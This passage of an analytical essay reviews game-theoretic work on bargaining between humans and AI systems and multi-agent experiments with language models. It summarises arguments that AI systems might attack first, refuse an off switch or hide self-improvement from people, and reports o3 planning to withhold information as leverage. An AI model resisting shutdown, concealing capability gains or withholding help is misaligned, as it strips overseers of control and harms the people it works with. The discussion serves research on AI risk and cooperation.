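Acemoglu (2002), in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?*, argues that commitment problems are central to explaining why societies adopt wasteful policies. People who hold political power can't bind their future actions, because no outside body can force them to keep an agreement. The ruler in this example understands the reform, and a better economist in the same position would also block it.

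### Bargaining between humans and AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein applies this reasoning to people and AI systems. He considers systems that can reason strategically, have goals that conflict with ours and are about as powerful as humanity. Much weaker systems would pose little threat, and much stronger ones would no more need to bargain with us than we need to bargain with ants.

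Goldstein expects AI systems to keep getting stronger as developers use more data and computing power. Some new abilities may appear suddenly, and AI may speed up its own development. People might therefore attack first, expecting AI systems to take back later whatever they concede today. AI systems that foresaw this might attack before people did.

Some of the most obvious bargains would shift power. An AI that agreed to have an off switch would become weaker, and people who let AI systems improve themselves would become weaker relative to those systems. Goldstein thinks no obvious compromise on self-improvement is possible, because even a limited amount would cause a limited shift in power. This seems too pessimistic. In Fearon's and Powell's models, limited shifts are the ones the parties can bargain over, and Goldstein himself cites Fearon's result that gradual changes are less dangerous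 than sudden ones.

The two sides might also disagree about who would win. If each is confident enough of winning, no division will satisfy both. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is likely because nobody has fought a war like this before, AI abilities are hard to measure, and the two sides may analyse evidence differently. Many people may also refuse to believe that an AI could be an opponent worth bargaining with.

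A war between people and AI might be unusually hard to limit once it began. Goldstein models the decision as a Stag Hunt, in which each side does best to limit its attacks if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. Human enemies often both have cities and civilians to protect, so sparing these is an obvious limit. AI systems might have neither, and their data centres might be inside human cities. One remedy he mentions draws on the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal to publish a "price list" for attacks. In a war with AI, the list might match each human city with a group of computers.

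One objection to Goldstein's argument is that a party that is getting stronger usually has reason to wait. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that rising states in Fearon's and Powell's models want peace so that they can keep growing. If the same were true of AI systems, that would be reassuring, at least as long as they didn't expect people to attack. But Monteiro and Debs are criticizing the models, because Germany and Japan were weak but rising when they went to war in the Second World War.

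A more serious objection is that people build the AI systems they would be afraid of. In the two-year example, B can stop A's growth only by fighting, but developers could stop training more powerful systems without defeating the existing ones. If they didn't stop, they would probably be afraid that rival developers would continue, so the hardest bargain might be between groups of people.

AI systems also may not act as one party. Goldstein suggests that they could vote online, pool money through digital currencies and eventually form a government, or fight a guerrilla war without one. But an AI system may have as much to fear from its successors as people do. If the next generation will have different goals, today's systems will also lose power, and they might either side with people who want to slow development or act while they still have power.

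A stable balance of power wouldn't necessarily bring peace either. Powell notes that a state may prefer to fight if guarding against a rival forever would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. If people had to monitor AI systems constantly, some might prefer to fight for the same reason.

### Fear of being outwitted now

Even if nobody's power is about to change, B may have reason to distrust an offer from a cleverer party. Suppose A sends B a long contract. B gains 10 from signing a sound contract but loses 40 from signing one with a hidden trap, which benefits A. B can't tell which kind it has received. A contract drawn up at random would have a 5 per cent chance of containing a trap, so B would gain 7.5 on average by signing it.

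But A can examine many possible contracts and send one with a trap if it finds one. B's prospects then depend on how many A can examine:

| Contracts A can examine | Chance that A finds a trap | B's average gain from signing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 7.5 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 23% | −1.3 |
| 20 | 64% | −22.1 |
| 100 | 99% | −39.7 |

B should sign if A can examine up to four contracts, and refuse if A can examine five or more. B reads contracts equally well in every row, so its reason to refuse comes from A's greater ability. This also hurts an honest A, because if A can examine 20 contracts, B should sign only if it is at least 69 per cent sure that A would never use a trap.

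The more intelligent party, A, can't easily reassure the less intelligent party, B, about a contract, because a dishonest A could explain it just as convincingly. B may therefore do best to refuse every contract it can't check, even though it will miss some good deals. That gives A a reason to write contracts that B can understand.

### What stronger negotiators gain

The weaker side doesn't always know that it is at a disadvantage. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees, without consulting them during negotiations. Each employee had $100 to spend. The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest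 model.

On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, which are large differences compared with the median price of $12. One buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bicycle when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. People represented by Opus also completed about two more deals each.

People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for people with Opus, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Telling a model to bargain aggressively made no clear difference to prices once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

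The participants were volunteers at one company, trading fairly cheap things with colleagues. Opus may also have done better partly by finding better opportunities, as Anthropic acknowledges. And someone who gains less from a deal can still be better off than without it. A person who sold an unwanted bicycle for $38 may still have been glad to sell it, and would have been stuck with it if they had refused to deal with a stronger negotiator.

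*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) found that weaker models sometimes agreed to deals that lost money. The study ran 9,840 negotiations among nine language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each negotiation, a buyer who knew the demand for a product and a seller who didn't had to agree on a quantity and a payment. The weakest group of models accepted a contract that lost money for one party in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle group and zero for the strongest.

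In many of the negotiations both sides used the same model, so these losses don't show how often a strong model outwitted a weak one. The models also had the formulas for their profits, so a weak model could have avoided a loss by checking its arithmetic. Of all the negotiations, 98.9 per cent ended in agreement, and the weaker models seem to have been too willing to sign rather than too suspicious.

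A more capable model usually got a larger share when it bargained with a weaker one from the same company. Swapping the buyer and seller roles changed the shares by about 17 percentage points. But ability predicted shares poorly when models from different companies bargained. Alibaba's best model kept only 27 per cent of the gains when it sold to top models from the other companies. The patience that Liang and Xu told each model to show mattered far more, accounting for 90 per cent of the variation in shares that their design produced. So if B knows only that A is more intelligent, B may have little idea how badly it would do in a negotiation.

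### What a stronger party could offer

A also loses when B refuses, and an intelligent A should be able to work out why B is refusing. In the two-year example, A gets only 50 if B attacks. If A instead agrees to limit its growth so that B's chance of winning next year is 0.4, B can accept a deal that gives it all of this year's prize and 30 next year, leaving A with 70 instead of 50. Tingley mentions a 2009 result by Chadefaux that parties can eliminate this kind of commitment problem if they can bargain over power itself.

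A promise to limit growth is more credible than a promise to share next year's prize, because B may be able to see A breaking the limit while B is still strong enough to respond. But A's growth has to be visible, and slow enough to give B time. The growth of an army or a railway often is. An AI system might improve through a software change that nobody else could see, and a more intelligent system would probably be better at hiding the change. Goldstein recommends both limiting the growth of AI capabilities and finding better ways to measure them, and the limit would depend heavily on the measurements.

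Goldstein also recommends more trade between people and AI systems, because trade makes war more costly. Suppose war this year would cost B 40 instead of 10. War would then be worth only 100 to B, and A could prevent it by conceding this year's prize. But A would still concede nothing next year. Trade would keep the peace by making B too dependent on A to fight, and B might refuse to trade if it foresaw this.

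Goldstein also proposes including AI systems in democratic politics, or helping them form a democratic state of their own, because democracies almost never fight each other. The evidence for that pattern comes entirely from states run by people. If AI systems could copy themselves easily and each copy could vote, giving them the vote might itself cause the shift in power that people feared.

A guarantor could enforce the division that gives B 140 and A 60, but it would have to remain stronger than A even after A had outgrown B. A deposit like the one described earlier has a similar weakness, because A must never become able to seize it. If such devices did work, it might be enough for A alone to have them. *The Political Coase Theorem* reports a laboratory experiment in which people reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even if some players had more ways than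 others. However, the rules of a laboratory game enforce such commitments, and A and B would need another means of enforcement.

If B fears being outwitted, it needs different protections. B could hire an adviser to read A's contracts. Without an adviser, signing is worthwhile for B only if A can examine no more than four contracts. An adviser who catches nine traps out of ten raises that limit to 44, but an A that could examine 200 would still be too dangerous. B also has to trust the adviser, and may be no better at judging the advice than at judging the contract. A might bribe a human adviser, and an AI adviser might share A's goals.

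It may be safer to stop A from choosing the contract. If an independent body wrote a standard contract before anyone knew who would sign it, the chance of a trap would return to 5 per cent, however clever A was. B could also insist on terms simple enough to check for itself, but a short contract leaves many things out, and a clever A may be able to exploit those gaps without breaking the terms. For the weakest models, Liang and Xu recommend an automatic check that rejects any contract that would lose money. The check only works if B knows how to calculate what a contract is worth.

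Small trial deals limit how much B can lose at once, and the prospect of more deals gives A a reason to stay honest. But ten small, honest deals give B little evidence about whether to trust A with a large one, because A would have behaved the same way if it were planning to cheat later.

A's intelligence can help it design these protections, but it can't make B trust them. B can rely only on protections that would work even if A were dishonest, and A has to put them in place while B can still refuse or fight back. Once A is much stronger, it has little to gain from limiting its own power. If A is far-sighted, it would therefore make its offer early, and would have to accept gaining power more slowly and using contracts simple enough for B to understand. That may mean giving up many of the most valuable deals its intelligence would let it find.

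## Experiments with language models of different ability

Researchers can vary ability much more with language models than with students. They can run a game with copies of one model, then repeat it with copies of a stronger one. Most of the following experiments use identical models within each group, unlike the negotiation studies described earlier, which paired strong models with weak ones. Many compare ordinary models with "reasoning models", which write out a long series of steps before they answer.

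### Reasoning models that stop contributing

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a public goods game, in which each player decides how much to pay into a shared fund. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. Each player had 20 tokens per round to pay in or keep, and the fund returned 1.6 times what it received, split equally. If all seven share one fund, a player gets back only 0.23 tokens for each token they pay in, so each player does better by keeping their tokens. But if everyone pays in all 20 tokens, each ends the round 12 tokens better off than if nobody pays.

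Before each round, the players also chose whether to join a group that allowed rewards and punishments. A reward cost the giver 1 token and gave the recipient 1. A punishment also cost 1 but took 3 from its target.

The four ordinary models, all from 2024, contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, compared with 18.3 for people in an earlier experiment of the same kind. OpenAI's first reasoning models, also from 2024, contributed much less, averaging 9.2 tokens for o1-preview and 5.4 for o1-mini. The latter contributed 5 tokens or fewer 69 per cent of the time. Each model had five runs, except o1-preview and the highest setting of o3-mini, which had one each.

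OpenAI's o3-mini (2025) can reason with low, medium or high effort. As effort increased, average contributions rose from 9.3 tokens to 11.1 and then 12.6, but average earnings fell from 43.7 to 41.5 and then 37.0. At high effort, the players earned less than the 40 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. With contributions of 12.6, they should have earned about 47.5 each. Punishment probably explains the difference, because each punishment destroys 4 tokens and the ratio of punishments to rewards rose from 0.22 to 0.88.

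Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also examined the reasons the models gave for their choices. Models whose cooperation grew over time appealed to the common good far more often than o1-mini did. The cooperation of o1-mini collapsed, and its reasons mentioned Nash equilibrium and free-riding more often. But the instructions deliberately gave the players no goal, so a reasoning model may have treated the game as an exercise in maximising its own tokens, in which case it solved the exercise correctly.

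In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), Li and Shirado varied how much a single model reasoned. GPT-4o (2024) played one round of a four-player public goods game. It contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. Its contribution rate fell by about 60 per cent when it first broke the decision into five or six steps, and with 15 steps it contributed in only a third of trials. Asking it to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect. However, GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to "ensure self-interest", so the steps may have introduced a selfish goal as well as more reasoning.

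Li and Shirado then compared ordinary and reasoning models from four developers in single games. The table shows how many times out of 100 each model cooperated.

| Ordinary model → reasoning model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

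Reasoning reduced cooperation in every row, but the size of the drop varied widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated far more with extended thinking than DeepSeek-V3 did without any. Defecting also gives a player a higher payoff when a game is played only once, so a model that reasons well about its own payoff should defect more. More intelligent people did so in one experiment with a one-shot dilemma.

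Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1, a reasoning model, together in groups of four for ten rounds, with 100 runs for each mix. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of only o1 earned 740 because of defection. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on its contributions, but groups with more copies of o1 earned less.

This seems to contradict the experiments with students, in which the high-scoring groups learned to cooperate over repeated rounds, but o1 had less reason to consider the future than the students did. The students knew they would probably meet the same partner again, while Li and Shirado told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, partly so that the models couldn't apply published advice about repeated games.

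### Attacking or waiting

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) tests a game in which restraint is much riskier. In each period, players either attack or do nothing, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. The outcomes rank as in a Prisoner's Dilemma, with attacking as defection, but a victim can't retaliate later.

GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet each played 20 games in each of four versions, for a total of 320. The share of games that ended in war was

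- 65 per cent with two players who didn't know how long the game would last
- 81 per cent with three players
- 100 per cent with two players who knew it would last exactly ten periods
- 42.5 per cent with two players who didn't know the length but could send public messages.

When the models knew how long the game would last, they often wrote out the backward induction argument. They also acted on it early, and 60 of the 80 wars began in the first period. Claude Sonnet never fought when the length was unknown, but all its games ended in war when the length was known. Chupilkin thinks a third player made war more likely because the models paid more attention to the chance that someone would strike first.

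GPT-5 kept the peace less often than the smaller, less capable GPT-5 Mini, in three of its 80 games compared with 20. But Claude Sonnet kept the peace in 54 games, which is hard to attribute to a lack of ability.

The models may also have understood the game differently. Chupilkin's instructions ranked the outcomes but didn't give them numerical values, so there are at least two reasonable ways to read them. If players benefit from peace in every period, as Claude Sonnet assumed, waiting could be worth much more than a surprise attack. If only the final outcome counts, attacking is better whatever the other player does, as GPT-5 argued.

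### Failing to give help that costs nothing

All these games reward selfish behaviour. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, removed that reward to see whether models would cooperate. Ten copies of a model started with 100 pieces of information divided among them and played 20 rounds. Each player always had two tasks, each needing four pieces. Players could see who held each piece and ask for it. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept a copy. All players were instructed to maximise the group's revenue. A simple program completed about 204 tasks per game by always asking for the pieces it needed, always sending the pieces requested and submitting every finished task.

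Players could fail because they lacked competence or because they withheld help. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues ran two more versions. In one, the system automatically requested every missing piece, so players only had to share information and submit tasks. In the other, it automatically answered every request truthfully, so they only had to ask and submit. The table gives completed tasks as a percentage of the simple program's total, averaged over five runs in the normal version. All the models date from 2025.

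| Model | Normal game | Automatic requests | Automatic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

o3 did almost perfectly when the system answered for it, but very badly when it had to answer others. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3 understood the task and withheld help. In 39 per cent of its private notes, it planned to hold back information or use it as leverage, though the game had no market. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem. It shared well enough, but often failed to ask for what it needed.

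Two details make this conclusion less certain. In the normal game, o3-mini truthfully answered 95 per cent of requests, which doesn't look like withholding. Yet its output fell by two thirds when the system made the requests, perhaps because so many requests confused it. In one note, o3 wrote that it would wait before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", but senders keep their copies, so it may have misunderstood the rules.

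The study's results don't show that more capable models cooperate less, although its title suggests they do. Across the eight models, the correlation between completed tasks and a model's rating in a public ranking of chatbots was only 0.16, which could easily be due to chance. o3 did worse than the weaker o3-mini, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Models can also fail at a joint task without withholding anything. In *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), two agents each add a different feature to the same software. The features are compatible but affect overlapping parts of the code, so the agents need to coordinate. They can message each other at any time. A pair succeeds if its combined code passes the tests for both features.

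The benchmark has 652 tasks, and Khatua and colleagues tested five models on it. Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents, both from 2025, succeeded about 25 per cent of the time, roughly half as often as a single agent that built both features. Two smaller Qwen models lost less by working in pairs, but they also succeeded much less often alone. The loss was largest on tasks of medium difficulty, presumably because agents can complete the easiest tasks despite poor coordination and fail the hardest even when working alone.

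Letting agents message each other reduced conflicting edits but didn't increase success. Khatua and colleagues found that many messages were vague, late or wrong, and that agents broke their promises and misjudged what their partners knew or planned. The agents had almost no conflict of interest, so these were failures of coordination. A single agent avoids such failures because it has nobody to coordinate with, and Dai expected AI systems to gain this advantage by merging.

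### Crowds and limited capacity

More players can make coordination harder even when each follows a sensible rule. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied seven agents sharing a resource with room for between one and six of them, like cars that need a charging point. In each round, each agent either tries to use the resource or holds back. If there is room for everyone who tries, those who tried gain a point and the others lose one. If too many try, those who tried lose a point and the others gain one.

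The title is misleading, because Johnson didn't increase the ability of the individual models. They were all small by current standards, with 124 to 410 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Johnson made the group more sophisticated by mixing different models and letting them adjust to their results and form factions with similar agents. The simplest group tried at random. Johnson ran each version that used different models 20 times for 500 rounds at each capacity.

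The effect of sophistication depended on the ratio of the resource's capacity to the number of agents. When the ratio was below about one half, the simplest group overloaded the resource least often. When it was higher, groups of different models that could adjust almost eliminated overloads. Johnson attributes this to factions. Agents that could form them usually split into two opposing groups of three with one left over, and three cars arriving together will overload two charging points but not five.

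Factions can also help, because they keep the whole group from acting in unison. When the resource had little room, it was overloaded about 12 percentage points less often if agents could form factions than if they could only adjust individually. When it had room for only one agent, some faction members won in 84 per cent of rounds, although the resource was overloaded 92 per cent of the time. An agent also wins by holding back when too many others try, so these members may not have got much use from the resource.

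The simplest group also had an advantage, because Johnson set each agent's chance of trying to the capacity divided by the number of agents. With two places for seven agents, each tries with probability 2/7, so more than two will try in about 32 per cent of rounds. No agent could have chosen this rate itself, because none knew the capacity or the size of the group. The result therefore partly reflects the difference between a rule set by the designer and agents that had to adjust for themselves. With five places, the same rule leads to overloads in about 36 per cent of rounds, and the more sophisticated groups did much better.

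Johnson's best evidence about the effect of greater ability is a separate test that he credits to Mori and colleagues. They put GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the same game, and the larger models did worse.

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when many people use AI assistants and copy whoever does best. Three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, wrote strategies for three games. Half the instructions were for strategies that served the group, and half were for selfish ones. Each model then turned its strategies into code, which gave the researchers 9,216 programs and let them test groups of up to 256.

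Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who began with a mix of models and instructions, and who were more likely to switch to another user's choice if that user earned more. They ran the simulation 100 times for each game and group size. The table shows the final results on a scale from 0, the worst possible total, to 100, the best.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying into a shared fund | 65 | 4 |
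| Averting a disaster that at least half must pay to prevent | 57 | 23 |
| Harvesting a resource that regrows | 91 | 15 |

In groups of 64, between 81 and 91 per cent of users ended up with selfish instructions. One reason is that contributors get less back in larger groups. For example, the shared fund doubles what players pay in and splits the result equally, so someone who pays in 1 gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups also do better because some groups of four contain, by chance, only cooperative assistants, and these groups earn so much that other users copy them.

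These results are bad even though the models' capability didn't change as the groups grew. Each user did better by choosing an assistant that took advantage of the others. The assistants also had no way to talk to each other or build reputations.

### Stronger models that keep more promises

More capable models cooperate better in some games. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), two copies of a model cross a board of coloured squares. Entering a square requires giving up a chip of the same colour. One player starts with red chips, the other with blue, and each also has two green ones. The players can promise to give up chips for each other's later moves, but nothing forces them to keep their promises. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, and each unused chip earns 5.

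Wyse and colleagues tested six models on 80 boards, usually with one run per board. The larger of two Qwen 3 models broke 39 per cent of its promises, and the smaller broke 94 per cent. Llama 4 Maverick broke 13 per cent, compared with 53 per cent for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. In both families, pairs of the larger model earned more together than pairs of the smaller one. A player could also break a promise because it had run out of chips, so the larger models may have broken fewer promises partly because they planned better.

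Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite a similar result from GovSim, a 2024 simulation of shared resources by Piatti and colleagues, in which smaller models used up the resource despite good intentions. In both games, a player has to plan ahead to cooperate well, either by saving chips for a promise or by judging how much it can safely take. Contributing in a single public goods game needs no planning, so more ability can't make it easier, though it can help a player find the argument for keeping its tokens.

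### Contracts that the models wrote

Wyse and colleagues also let the players negotiate a contract before they moved. The two players discussed which squares each would pay for, and a separate model turned their agreement into code. If both accepted the code, the game made the payments automatically. A player that couldn't make a payment scored zero for the whole game.

With these contracts, the players' combined score rose from 77 to 89 per cent of the maximum. On boards where neither could finish without the other, both finished 79 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent without a contract. But when the players kept the agreement in ordinary language and a judge model decided what it covered, both finished only 46 per cent of the time.

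The agreements were about equally generous under both kinds of contract, so generosity doesn't explain the worse result. Each player agreed to cover about 1.3 squares, but on these boards each needed help with two, so they still had to trade for the rest. Players with contracts in code proposed an average of 3.0 further trades per game, while those with contracts in ordinary language proposed only 1.4, often because they thought the contract already covered what they needed.

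On boards where only one player needed help, contracts in code raised the weaker player's reward by 68 per cent and did not significantly change the stronger player's. Another kind of contract let players promise each other points for finishing. On 39 per cent of these boards, such contracts gave points to only one player. Take-it-or-leave-it offers also gained the stronger player an average of 7.4 points. This agrees with the theory of commitment devices, in which enforcement can support very unequal deals as well as equal ones.

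### Instructions, bonuses and messages

Simpler changes can help too. Yadav and colleagues tried three in their information-sharing game:

- **A protocol** told players to ask for what they needed, send what others asked for, and submit finished tasks immediately.
- **A bonus** paid the sender 10 per cent of a task's value for each piece it shared.
- **Less visibility** hid the other players' earnings, public notices and the player's own earlier notes.

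The bonus almost tripled o3's output, from 17 to about 49 per cent of the simple program's total. The protocol roughly doubled GPT-5-mini's output, from 39 to 77 per cent. Yadav and colleagues say that protocols help models that lack competence and bonuses help models that withhold help. GPT-5-mini doesn't fit this pattern well, because the earlier test had classified it as withholding help, yet the protocol improved its output more than the bonus did. It may have accepted the group's goal without working out what that goal required.

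The bonus was also larger than it sounds, because each task needs four pieces. If a task's owner started with none of them, the group could earn up to 40 per cent of the task's value in bonuses. Claude Sonnet 4, which already cooperated well, did slightly worse with the bonus and 15 per cent worse with less visibility. It may have relied on the hidden information to coordinate.

In Chupilkin's game, players fought fewer wars when they could exchange messages, even though they could break their promises. Some players promised to wait if the other did. A GPT-5 player proposed that neither side should attack without announcing it one round ahead, which would remove the fear of a surprise attack if both kept to it. But 27 of the 34 wars with messages were one-sided, compared with 25 of 52 without them, so some players may have trusted a partner that was about to attack.

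Messages helped much less in CooperBench, where the agents had little reason to mislead each other. To coordinate, each agent had to explain exactly which lines of code it would change, early enough for the other to adapt, rather than just offer reassurance about its intentions.

### Separating ability from training

Models that differ in ability usually differ in training as well, so it is hard to tell which difference explains their behaviour. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) reports an experiment that changed the training but left ability, as measured by standard tests, about the same. Kumar and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-32B further on invented articles about why people use AI. One copy was trained on articles in which most users want to help others, and another on articles in which most want to exploit them.

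Kumar and colleagues put one of these copies into a group with four other agents that shared a resource. With the copy trained on text about exploitative users, all 15 groups used up the resource before 12 simulated months had passed. With the copy trained on text about helpful users, 14 of 15 groups lasted all 12 months. Most of the study's main results also appeared in a second model, OLMo 3.1. Training can therefore change whether a group succeeds without changing its members' ability much. The gap between GPT-4o and o1 could similarly come from o1's training as well as its extra reasoning.

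Instructions can matter as much. Willis and colleagues tested strategies for the shared fund against every possible history of play. Claude Haiku 4.5's strategies cooperated 68 per cent of the time when the model was told to serve the group, and 8 per cent when it was told to be selfish. Experiments that don't state a goal, such as those by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, may mainly measure which goal a model assumes.

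Models' training data also includes a great deal of writing about these games, including textbook explanations of the single Prisoner's Dilemma and backward induction. A model that recognises the game can repeat the textbook answer, which is to defect, and a more capable model is more likely to recognise it. This could explain why the models in Chupilkin's experiment followed backward induction more strictly than most people do. It explains much less about Yadav and colleagues' game or CooperBench, where models failed to work together even though defection isn't the textbook answer.

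The results also go out of date quickly. o1 was one of the first reasoning models, and developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments. Several studies used small models or few runs to save money. A better test of ability would compare models of different sizes that had received the same training, in an unfamiliar game with clear goals. The comparison of two Qwen 3 models in Wyse and colleagues' board game comes fairly close to this, and the larger model kept more of its promises.
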